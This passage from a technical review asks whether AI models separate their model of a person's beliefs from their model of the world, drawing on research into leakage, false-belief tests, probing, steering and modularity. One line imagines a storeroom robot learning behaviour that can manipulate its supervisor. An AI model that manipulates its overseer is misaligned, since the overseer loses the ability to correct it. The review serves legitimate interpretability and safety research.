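As in the earlier example of the two storerooms, we can't tell from recordings of a supervisor who never makes a mistake whether her approval or the crate's position on shelf B starts the conveyor. A physics module trained on them can learn either rule. If we swap in a module for a supervisor who rejects 40% of the crates on B, the new module may predict her presses perfectly. But a physics module that learned the rule about shelf B has the first supervisor's standards built into it, so it will still predict that every crate on B leaves and will be wrong about 40% of them.

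Pan and colleagues observed an extreme form of leakage, which they call "training collapse", in some runs of Iso-Dream. The network for controllable things captured nearly all the movement in the scene, and the network for everything else learned almost nothing. The training objective required the controllable part to contain enough information to recover the system's actions, but it didn't always keep other information out.

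Milder leakage is harder to see, so Jha and colleagues measured it directly in CausalDreamer, which has one group of numbers for each of the four categories of control and reward. They rendered the same simulated episodes with two different backgrounds. Since the background didn't affect the reward, only the reward-irrelevant groups should have changed. On the two tasks tested, 21% and 26% of the change still appeared in the reward-relevant groups, compared with 56% and 54% in the corresponding parts of the original undivided code. But a background is probably easier to separate than a supervisor's belief, because a background has no connection with the task.

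CausalDreamer's later stages could also undo some of the separation. The network that predicts the future lets all four groups depend on the system's actions, and the reward predictor used for planning takes all four as input. In the storeroom, that reward predictor would be another model of the supervisor, so removing the groups meant for her would not necessarily remove what it had learned about her.

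### Reducing leakage

More varied data can remove the ambiguity that allows leakage. For example, an engineer could press the storeroom buttons at random overnight, and the physics module would learn that a rejected crate stays on shelf B. The person module would then need separate recordings of the supervisor at work. The overnight experiments would send some crates to the wrong place, and random actions can do more harm when people have to work together. Ghosh found that random actions could disrupt the cooperation the model was supposed to observe, especially in the narrow corridor. Ghosh advises against adding them uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety system.

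Another option is an information bottleneck, which penalises a module for storing more than it needs. Wang and colleagues use one because their controllable, reward-relevant part could otherwise contain everything and still satisfy the equations. IFactor adds objectives that encourage information about reward in some blocks and discourage it in others. But a bottleneck can remove something useful. When Liu, Huang and their co-authors trained policies on different combinations of IFactor's blocks, the best policy used both reward-relevant blocks. Policies did worse without the uncontrollable one, where the supervisor would probably be.

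In driving, too, an agent that ignores uncontrollable things when it acts did worse. After 500,000 steps on the simulated highway, that agent, Denoised MDP, earned an average return of 25, compared with about 60 for Iso-Dream++. The systems differ in other ways too, but Pan and colleagues attribute Iso-Dream++'s advantage to predicting the other vehicles.

To prevent training collapse, Iso-Dream++ tries several hypothetical actions from the same state. It rewards the controllable network for predicting different outcomes and penalises the other network for doing so. In a simulated task of spinning an object with a finger, the average score rose from 816 to 938, so better separation doesn't always reduce performance. But this penalty would be awkward for a human component. If the supervisor notices within one time step that the robot has turned the camera, a module that correctly predicts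 her reaction will be penalised. Training might then move the behaviour that the robot can manipulate into the controllable network, even though that is the behaviour a designer would most want to keep in the human component.

Designers can also freeze a module. Jha and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen, trained the four groups on top of it, and then froze the groups while training the model to predict them. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning scores rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on altered versions. Extra training without the division didn't help. But the divided model did worse on all three mazes with changed layouts, and neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in new environments. The researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

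Freezing a module prevents new leakage into it but preserves any leakage already there. If the frozen physics module has learned that crates on B always leave, it will keep making that prediction under the stricter supervisor. If the person module is trained to reduce the system's overall error and can affect those predictions, it may then learn to correct the physics module's mistake. Designers can avoid this by training the person module only on the supervisor's button presses. The mistake about the conveyor will then remain in the physics module, where a swap test can reveal it.

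## Do language models keep what a person believes apart from what is true?

Language models learn by predicting text, without separate built-in modules for people and everything else. That text often describes people who are wrong about something. A model that tracked only the facts would predict poorly what those people say next, so training should favor tracking their beliefs too. Researchers can test whether a model does this by writing stories in which a character is mistaken, asking about either the character's belief or the facts, and comparing the network's activity in the two cases.

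### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The child, who knows what is inside, has to say what the person thinks is inside. A child who answers "popcorn" hasn't separated the person's belief from the truth.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed early results with language models. Michal Kosinski tested models on forty stories that an assistant had written for the study, so that the models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories, but in 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes could make it fail. In one altered story, the mislabelled bag of popcorn is transparent. The person can see the popcorn,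 so the label shouldn't matter. Failures on stories like this suggested that GPT-3.5 had learned the usual pattern of the test rather than how seeing leads to believing.

Newer models are harder to mislead. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) tested four models that write out intermediate steps before answering, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. The models were nearly perfect on standard stories and passed most of the new alterations, which the researchers based on Ullman's principles. Claude did worse on the alterations with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

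Almost every model still failed on two kinds of altered story. In one such story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the altered stories are easy only for a reader who can picture the scene. Models have improved since then, but in the October textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still describe model performance as human-level on many tests and brittle under simple changes.

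Smaller models with public weights show the same gradual improvement. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) studied 41 of them, and the larger ones responded more strongly to what a character knew.

These scores don't show how a model represents beliefs. The model could keep a full copy of the world for each character, or it could work out a character's belief only when a question requires it. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to edit one person's belief without changing anything else.

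### Reading two points of view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used separate probes for what a character believes and what is true. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and gave both to the language model Mistral-7B. They trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor would think it was true.

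They did this for every attention head, a component that moves information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads carried both facts, so a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of what was true and what she believed.

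To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activity of the most informative heads as it answered:

new activity = old activity + α · σ · θ

Here θ is a direction learned by a probe, σ is how much the activity normally varies along it, and α is the strength of the push. Pushing towards "Noor believes it and it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%. Random directions had almost no effect. Pushing only towards "Noor believes it" didn't help either, possibly because the model's signal for the truth was much stronger.

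This shows that the directions affect the answers, but not that the model became better at working out who had seen what. Mistral's accuracy on stories where the character did see the change fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek give the false-belief answer more often.

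Representations of belief can also be fragile. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Matteo Bortoletto and others extended the probing to more model families and sizes. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the study found that representations of characters' beliefs became more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. When the prompt changed, the representation of what was true stayed fairly stable, but the representation of a character's belief shifted even with changes that should make no difference. An alarm that uses a probe to read a supervisor's belief might therefore fail when someone rewords the instructions.

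Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied similar methods to models that take video as well as text. Their animations show two characters in three rooms, where a closed door blocks a character's view. With steering, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, got both versions right in 31% of cases, up from 24%. The evidence for a separate belief is weaker than in the barista stories, because the probe's labels depended both on whether the model was given the right character's viewpoint and on whether the stated belief followed from it.

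A model can answer every false-belief question correctly by treating every character as mistaken, a failure that false-belief tests alone would miss. In the same study, GPT-4o, given both video and text, answered all the false-belief questions correctly but only 6% of the questions in which the door was open and the character had seen everything. Llama-3.3-70B, given only the text, scored 100% and 0% on the same two kinds of question.

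### Lookbacks

Probes and steering don't show how a model works out what a person believes. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

A transformer keeps an activity vector for each word and updates it layer by layer. Llama stores ordering IDs in the vectors for the characters, objects and drinks. Each ID encodes whether the item came first or second among its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee all came second. By layers 33 to 38, the vector for "coffee" holds the IDs of Carla and the cup along with its own, binding the three together.

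When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the end of the prompt. The model uses them to find the word with matching IDs, "coffee", and fetches that word's own ID, "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback. From layer 34 to layer 52, the end of the prompt holds this ID but not yet the word "coffee". Between layers 52 and 56, the answer lookback uses the ID to find the word.

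A swap experiment supports this account. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea" and its ID is "first drink". They copied the activity at the end of the second story's prompt into the same place in the original. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases. But copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied ID meant "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

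Bob can't see what Carla does, so when asked what he believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer should be "coffee". The model handles the second case with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. It assigns a separate ID to the sentence about who can see whom. At later words, the model uses a copy of this ID to look back at that sentence and retrieve information about Carla, probably her ordering ID.

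To find when this happens, the researchers again copied activity between stories, this time from one in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Copying only the activity at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only the activity at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were copied together. We would expect this if each place holds half of a reference and the halves have to match.

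The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models, including one with 405 billion weights, and report that it extends to another set of stories. But they chose 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The restaurant story also contains no false beliefs, since Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't. The lookbacks show how a model tracks who knows what, but tracking a character's belief that contradicts the truth is a harder test.

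The mechanism stores the link between Carla and the coffee in the vector for "coffee" rather than in one for Carla. As with object slots, an engineer who searched only the part of the network that represents Carla would miss some of the model's information about her.

### One slot for both colours

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested language models on prompts in which a character's belief contradicts the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model must then complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two colours varies, so the model can't succeed by always repeating the last one mentioned. The researchers used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion weights, because models with about 3 billion couldn't reliably track what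 characters had seen.

Steele and colleagues used interchange interventions to find a small set of directions in the model's activity that controls the colour in its answer. Copying only the activity along these directions from a "red" run into a "blue" run changes the answer to "red". They call these directions the value slot, which is unrelated to object slots.

The value slot holds "blue" or "red" without marking it as a belief or a fact. Directions found using questions about Anna had nearly as much effect on questions about the cup. This effect would have been small if the model stored Anna's beliefs separately. On a scale where 1 is the full effect on the kind of question used to find the directions, the effect on the other kind was 0.87 to 0.95, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The result was similar with materials instead of colours.

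The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. Some stories don't state Anna's belief, only that she saw Ben paint the cup blue and didn't see it repainted red. In models without instruction training, directions found using stated beliefs had 0.74 to 0.97 of their full effect on inferred ones, and the reverse was similar. In one instruction-trained Qwen model, the effect of stated-belief directions on inferred beliefs dropped to 0.47.

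Stated and inferred beliefs reach the slot by different routes. In stories with two painters, changing which one the character could see changed the inferred belief about 99% of the time. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who she could see almost never changed it. The inferred beliefs therefore depend on what the character observes, as the supervisor's beliefs do in the formula for the split. Steele and colleagues didn't find which parts of the network carry out this inference, but they suggest the visibility lookback does.

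### The routers

If the value slot doesn't mark whose colour it holds, something else must select the right one, and the researchers found it at the end of the question. Given the incomplete sentence "The cup is", the models usually answered with the true colour, red. The researchers then copied in a small part of the activity from a different prompt, about someone's belief that a different object was, say, green. In all 90 test cases for each model, the answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to green. The copied activity therefore carried an instruction to report the belief, and not a colour of its own.

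A similar swap made models report the true colour instead of the believed one. Steele and colleagues call the two sets of directions the belief router and the reality router. The two sets are nearly separate. When the researchers used one router's directions in place of the other's, they got at most 0.16 of the effect in the main runs. Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, they had set 0.30 as the highest value that would count as evidence of separation.

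The swaps might have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also deleted the routers from ordinary runs. Without the belief router, OLMo-2's accuracy on questions about Anna fell from 95.6% to zero. Without the reality router, accuracy on questions about the cup fell from 100% to 2.2%. In both cases the model's answers shifted towards the other colour. Deleting the same number of random directions, or the router for the other kind of question, made almost no difference.

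In one Qwen model, the directions at the colour word that control the answer don't distinguish a colour from the sentence about Anna's belief from a colour from the sentence about reality. A linear probe applied at the same word separated the two with perfect accuracy, so the probe alone would have suggested a different conclusion.

The swap results also call for caution, because a method that searches for directions with a desired effect may find some that fit the researchers' hypothesis but aren't variables the model itself uses. Steele and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing only simple linear directions and comparing them with random ones, and the deletion results are good evidence that the model uses the routers. But one of their checks failed in Qwen. Copying the belief router's activity into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted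 the answers. The same check was uninformative in Mistral.

The prompts were also short and came from a few templates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models missed the researchers' own accuracy requirements on most of the five samples of items, though the 14-billion-parameter model met them on all five. No one has shown that the much larger models people use today have the same arrangement.

### What an engineer could change

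At least in these tests, the model seems to use one set of directions for values and a separate index that selects whose value to report, rather than keeping a second copy of the world for Anna. This is only half of the factored representation described at the start. The routers can change which view the model reports without changing either colour, but the colours don't have separate sets of dimensions for people and things.

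Suppose a language model controlled the storeroom robot and worked the same way. The crate is on shelf A, but the supervisor believes it is on shelf B. An engineer who wants to correct how the model represents her belief finds the directions that encode "shelf B" and overwrites them whenever the model gives a location. This would also change the model's answers about where the crate is, so the engineer would have to make the edit only when the model is answering a question about the supervisor.

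Deleting the belief router would cause a different problem. If the robot's model behaved like OLMo-2, it would answer questions about where the supervisor thinks the crate is with the crate's true location. It would still have a model of her, but one in which she is always right. An engineer who wants the truth instead of the supervisor's opinion would have more reason to strengthen the reality router than to delete the belief router.

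The belief router may not be specific to people, either. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account to fiction, counterfactuals and other times, and finds that they share a router as well as the value slot. Deleting it might therefore also damage a model's ability to discuss a novel or remember that the cup used to be green. (Whether a model uses different neurons for minds and for matter is a separate question, because a router is a set of directions that can involve many neurons.)

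Beliefs about beliefs follow a similar pattern. In one instruction-trained Qwen model, directions found using ordinary beliefs had 90% of their full effect on questions such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Steele and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model used a separate router for these nested questions. If this holds more widely, a model needs a new index to represent an extra level of belief but can reuse the same contents.

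### When the model already knows the answer

The colour of Anna's cup is arbitrary, so the model learned nothing about it in training. A person can also be wrong about a fact the model has learned well. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this case using a system of AI agents that designs and runs its own experiments. In one prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model must then give either the real location or the one James has in mind.

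Three models did surprisingly badly on questions about the character's belief, even though the prompt contained the answer. GPT-5.4 answered every factual question correctly but reported the stated belief only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% on the belief questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69%. These scores may depend on the multiple-choice format, which the researchers describe as a stress test. But they suggest that good results on questions about cups and colours may not carry over to cases in which the model has strong knowledge of its own.

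The agents could look inside smaller, open models. In Pythia-1B, they found one attention head important for questions about belief and three others important for questions about fact. Switching off the belief head reduced accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on factual questions at 71%. Switching off the three fact heads reduced accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on belief questions to 100%. Switching off random heads changed little.

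Each question compared two possible answers, so a model that had lost the information would score about 50%. Scores of 34% and 21% mean the model usually chose the other answer. This fits the router account, in which both answers remain available and a separate mechanism selects one.

The model could answer the belief questions correctly without understanding anything about James, though, by copying Los Angeles, the only location in the prompt. The first head might therefore be for copying rather than for beliefs. Switching it off barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text, which is some evidence that it isn't a general-purpose copying head. But the prompts about Anna's cup are a better test because they contain both colours.

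The order in which the abilities appeared in training is also consistent with copying. Pythia-1B was already good at the belief questions after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, while its ability to answer with the fact instead of the belief developed later and more gradually. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, it took 25 heads to account for the factual answers, so removing a few components may not work as well in bigger models.

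Wang and colleagues also used the heads to improve the models' answers. They used a small probe to identify whether the question was about a belief or a fact, then amplified the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model they tested and 8.8 in Pythia-1B, but only 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding an instruction to the prompt helped less in all three models.

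### From beliefs to actions

The storeroom robot needs to predict which button the supervisor will press, not just what she thinks. The questions in the cup experiments are only about beliefs, and a model can correctly identify what someone believes without using that belief to predict what she will do. In results that Zhu and colleagues list for older models, GPT-3.5 was right about a mistaken character's belief 69% of the time but about the character's next action only 19% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%.

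The two abilities seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms. When the researchers steered Mistral using directions found with belief questions, its accuracy at predicting the actions of mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%, though the test still used multiple-choice questions about a story.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use their representations of beliefs only when the context looks like a theory-of-mind problem. A better test would change the model's representation of a belief while it plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, in which players must reason about what others know without being asked. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has done this.

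## Do language models reason about minds and about matter with different parts?

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about people. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) describes a standard way to find the brain regions involved in reasoning about minds. Volunteers in a scanner read some stories about a person with a false belief and others about a photograph of a scene that has since changed. Both involve outdated information, but only the first kind involves a mind, so regions that respond more to the first kind probably help us reason about minds. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher described such a network in 2003. In 2016, Jason Fischer and others linked a different network to reasoning about physical events.

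A language model could have a similar division. The value slot and the routers don't show whether it does, since each can involve many neurons (single units in the model's layers). If reasoning about people used different neurons from reasoning about objects, an engineer could try to switch off one kind of reasoning and keep the other.

### Finding the neurons behind a task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for this division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. A typical physical task is to work out whether a rubber duck dropped in a bath floats or sinks, and a typical social task is to work out how someone feels after winning a competition.

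Every task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. In one pair, Ali has just won a competition in the first prompt and just lost it in the second. Researchers could test each neuron with an interchange intervention between the two prompts, but these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, so this would take millions of runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

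importance = (activity on original prompt − activity on altered prompt) × sensitivity of the answer

The sensitivity is a gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 when Ali wins and 0.5 when he loses, and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "joyful" over "sad" by 0.4. Its importance is then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds to winning but has no influence on the answer, or if it influences the answer but is equally active on both prompts.

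For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, that would be about 300 and 76 shared neurons, respectively. Two random sets of the same size would share only one or two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

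The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. Its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### Could the wording explain it?

Physical tasks mention ducks and chains, while social tasks mention friends and feelings, so the overlaps might reflect the prompts' topics rather than the reasoning they require.

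To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where chance is 25%. It usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, even though GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words. So the prompts alone don't produce the pattern. But GPT-2 is also much weaker in other ways, and a larger model may represent a prompt's topic more richly.

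In a second, more direct check, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures. The measure whose groups best matched the domains, a network that compares sentence meanings, scored only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity would predict. But this remaining effect was much smaller when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning (0.14 on a standardised scale) than when they controlled for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Some of the neuron sharing within domains therefore probably comes from subject matter.

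### What ablation did

Attribution patching is an approximation, so the researchers tested its results with ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on a different task, giving those neurons the values they would have had on the altered prompt. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but only if the neurons matter for the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results for each domain, in percentage points, were:

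| Domain | Its neurons, its own tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The result is weakest for social reasoning. Its neurons had the smallest effect on their own domain, and it is the only domain where the difference between the neurons' effects on their own domain and on other domains was not statistically significant.

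These averages combine the other three domains, so they don't directly show how separate social reasoning is from physical reasoning. Han and colleagues don't report that comparison, but simple arithmetic on their averages gives a good estimate. The nine physical tasks supplied neurons for tests on 37 tasks in other domains, which makes 333 pairs, and the nine social tasks did the same. Adding up the drops in all these pairs and subtracting the drops on formal tasks leaves little besides the 162 pairs that combine a social task with a physical one:

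(333 × 4.14 + 333 × 1.99 − 520 × 1.91) / 162 ≈ 6.5 points

The 520 is the number of pairs in which neurons from another domain were tested on a formal task. The calculation ignores language, which barely affects the other domains and is barely affected by them. Including language gives a value between about 5.8 and 7.3, assuming that ablating one domain's neurons never improves average accuracy in another.

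So ablating neurons from one of these two domains lowers scores in the other by about 6.5 points, averaged over both directions, compared with about 12 points within the same domain. On this measure, minds and matter are separated by roughly a factor of two, far less than the factor of ten between the overall averages. The overlaps also suggest a limited separation. Similar arithmetic suggests that a social task and a physical task overlap by roughly 4% to 8%, compared with 8.6% for two social tasks.

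Some of this overlap may come from the format of the tasks. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones show the model two worked examples before the question. The model could therefore be using the same neurons in both kinds of task to match a new case to the examples.

### What an engineer could remove

The specialised neurons are also a small part of what the model uses. When Han and colleagues widened the selection from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Removing more of the neurons for one ability also does more damage to the others. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the wider sets lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains.

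Deleting the most important neurons has very little effect. When the researchers set the top 0.1% to zero in the same model, instead of giving them misleading values, accuracy on other social tasks fell by 1.5 points. An engineer who tried to remove the model's understanding of people by deleting a social task's neurons would leave nearly all of it in place.

The method may also miss some of the neurons that track beliefs, because it measures activity only at the last word before the answer and only in the feed-forward part of each layer, not in the attention heads. The lookbacks that Llama uses to track what a character knows depend on attention and begin at earlier words. Also, only one of the nine social tasks is about beliefs, while the others are about emotions, goals, relationships and norms. In one example of the belief task, the model has to judge whether someone who sees a candle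 inside a bakery believes or doubts that the candle is there. The physical tasks don't involve keeping track of where something is, which is most of the information the storeroom robot needs about a crate.

### One clean module in six

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* reports a less encouraging result for a different kind of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks called experts, and a gating network sends each token to a few of them. One might therefore expect some experts to specialise in mathematics or Arabic, for example.

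Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. Each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that is always active. The researchers recorded which experts the model used for different kinds of text and chose a family of 16 experts for each of six areas: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They registered these families before ablating any experts, so they couldn't adjust the families to fit the results.

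To ablate a family, they stopped the gating network from selecting any of its experts. A family counted as a module if ablating it did clearly more damage in its own area than ablating 16 random experts did, and at most a third as much damage in any other area as in its own.

Arabic passed the test easily. The researchers measured damage as the rise in the model's prediction error per token, in nats. Removing the Arabic family raised error on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability. The largest increase elsewhere was 0.43 nats, on English.

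The other verdicts depended on how the researchers measured the damage:

- The Spanish family looked selective on one collection of texts. On Wikipedia articles, ablating it also damaged Arabic, and it passed the one-third test by only 0.002.
- The mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured how likely the model found the correct solutions. When they measured the share of problems solved, ablating it cost 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general knowledge, though these tests were small.
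- Ablating the code family had no measurable effect on solving programming problems, but greatly increased the model's error in predicting the text of those problems.

Three families passed on the raw figures, but only Arabic passed once the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. The same method did find the separate groups of experts that earlier work had reported in another model, so it can detect modules where they exist.

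This doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues. Salomone and colleagues did not test social or physical reasoning, and they ablated whole experts, each of which contains many neurons that could have different specialities. The two studies also define selectivity differently. Han and colleagues average the damage over all other domains, while Salomone and colleagues use the worst case.

The stricter definition affects the answer for minds and matter. To pass the one-third test, Han and colleagues' physical neurons could account for a drop of at most 5.3 points on social tasks, and their social neurons for a drop of at most 2.6 points on physical tasks. Those limits add up to about 8 points, but by the arithmetic above, the two drops add up to at least 11.5, so at least one of the two domains must fail the test.

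Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because it has its own script and vocabulary, which are visible in the text. Mathematics, code and general reasoning are harder to separate because they share steps of computation. With a single surviving family, this is only a guess. If it is right, reasoning about people should behave more like mathematics than like Arabic, because a sentence about a supervisor uses the same alphabet and most of the same words as a sentence about a crate. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also finds less localised specialisation in language models than in some brains, although it finds distinct clusters of components with different mixes of skills.

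### False beliefs, irony and boxes

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the social side of this question by asking whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. If the mechanisms are shared, a model may have a general representation of mental states that it uses for many purposes, rather than a separate set of tricks for each kind of test.

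Across 48 models, those that scored higher on theory of mind also tended to score higher on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language test scores did. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but a generally better model would probably score higher on both anyway.

The researchers therefore borrowed the method from brain scanning. They gave 20 models sets of stories that require reasoning about mental states and similar ones that don't. One set contrasted false beliefs with outdated photographs, maps and timetables. Another used a bargaining game, with questions about either what a player believed or how much money the player ended up with. The researchers found the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the model, and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same to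 an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than ablating control units did. General language ability showed no clear drop, but the effect on pragmatics was not clearly larger than the effect on general language, so the evidence that these units are specifically social is weak. The results also came mainly from the false-belief stories and the bargaining games. Ablating units chosen using stories about irony and deceit did not affect pragmatics more than ablating control units did, which is odd because those stories are the closest to pragmatics.

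A follow-up test on selected models is the most relevant to whether they handle people and things separately. It measured entity tracking, the ability to follow the state of things as a text describes changes to them, such as which box contains which object. Ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. The effect on solving analogies was less consistent.

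This makes sense because false-belief stories also require a model to track objects. To predict where Tom will look for his keys, it has to track where they were when he left. The photograph stories should have controlled for this, because they also involve information that goes out of date, such as a timetable, but they may not have matched the false-belief stories closely enough. Either way, units that respond to stories about minds seem to help track objects.

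### Training a model to have a social expert

If separate parts don't reliably appear on their own, designers can try to train them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built models with four experts in each layer, named after networks in the human brain: language, logic, social and world. They started from ordinary small language models of up to 3 billion parameters, made four copies of every layer to serve as the experts, and added a gating network that sends each token to one expert.

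Training had three stages. First, the researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to questions about mathematics, social situations and general knowledge. Another language model labelled each sentence with the expert it belonged to, and each expert learned only from its own sentences. Next, the researchers froze the experts and trained the gating network to choose between them. Finally, they trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples with no labels. The experts mostly kept their specialised roles during this last stage, although they could have lost them.

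The gating network's choices match human judgement fairly well. When people rated sentences for how much they concerned mental states, their ratings correlated at 0.7 with the probability of using the social expert. Removing the logic expert caused large drops on mathematics tests, as removing the language expert did on everything. Removing the social expert slightly improved mathematics. Results were less clear on a broad set of reasoning puzzles, because some of them relied on several experts at once.

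So a designer can build a language model with a social part and remove that part without harming the model's arithmetic. But arithmetic is an easy case, because it has little to do with people. Predicting what happens to a crate without the social part would be a harder test. None of the four experts in AlKhamissi and colleagues' model corresponds to an environment component. They trained the world expert on general knowledge, including biology, trivia and descriptions of fictional worlds, along with some everyday physical and spatial reasoning, but they assigned physics problems to the logic expert. They mention a module for intuitive physics as a possible extension.

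Some evidence also suggests that social reasoning isn't confined to the social expert. When the researchers looked for the units most selective for difficult reasoning problems, they found them mainly in the logic expert, as intended. The same search for theory of mind picked out the social expert less successfully, though it worked better in the larger model. They note that this search used only ten pairs of stories, which may be too few.

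The design allows this kind of leakage. The gating network routes each token separately at every layer, so a token can pass through the social expert at one layer and carry information about a person into the logic expert at the next. The other experts were also trained on the same 939,000 examples and may have learned about people from them, and removing the social expert would leave that knowledge in place.

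Designers may not need new modules to make social information more prominent in a model's activity. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) specialised three models in subjects such as social life, space or numbers, either by fine-tuning them or just by prompting them to focus on the subject. They used each version's activity to predict brain scans of people listening to or reading text. Each version tended to best predict the brain regions for its own subject. This held in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and was statistically significant in 12. A prompt can evidently change how prominent social information is, but the comparison uses the activity of a whole layer, so it can't show whether that information has its own place there.

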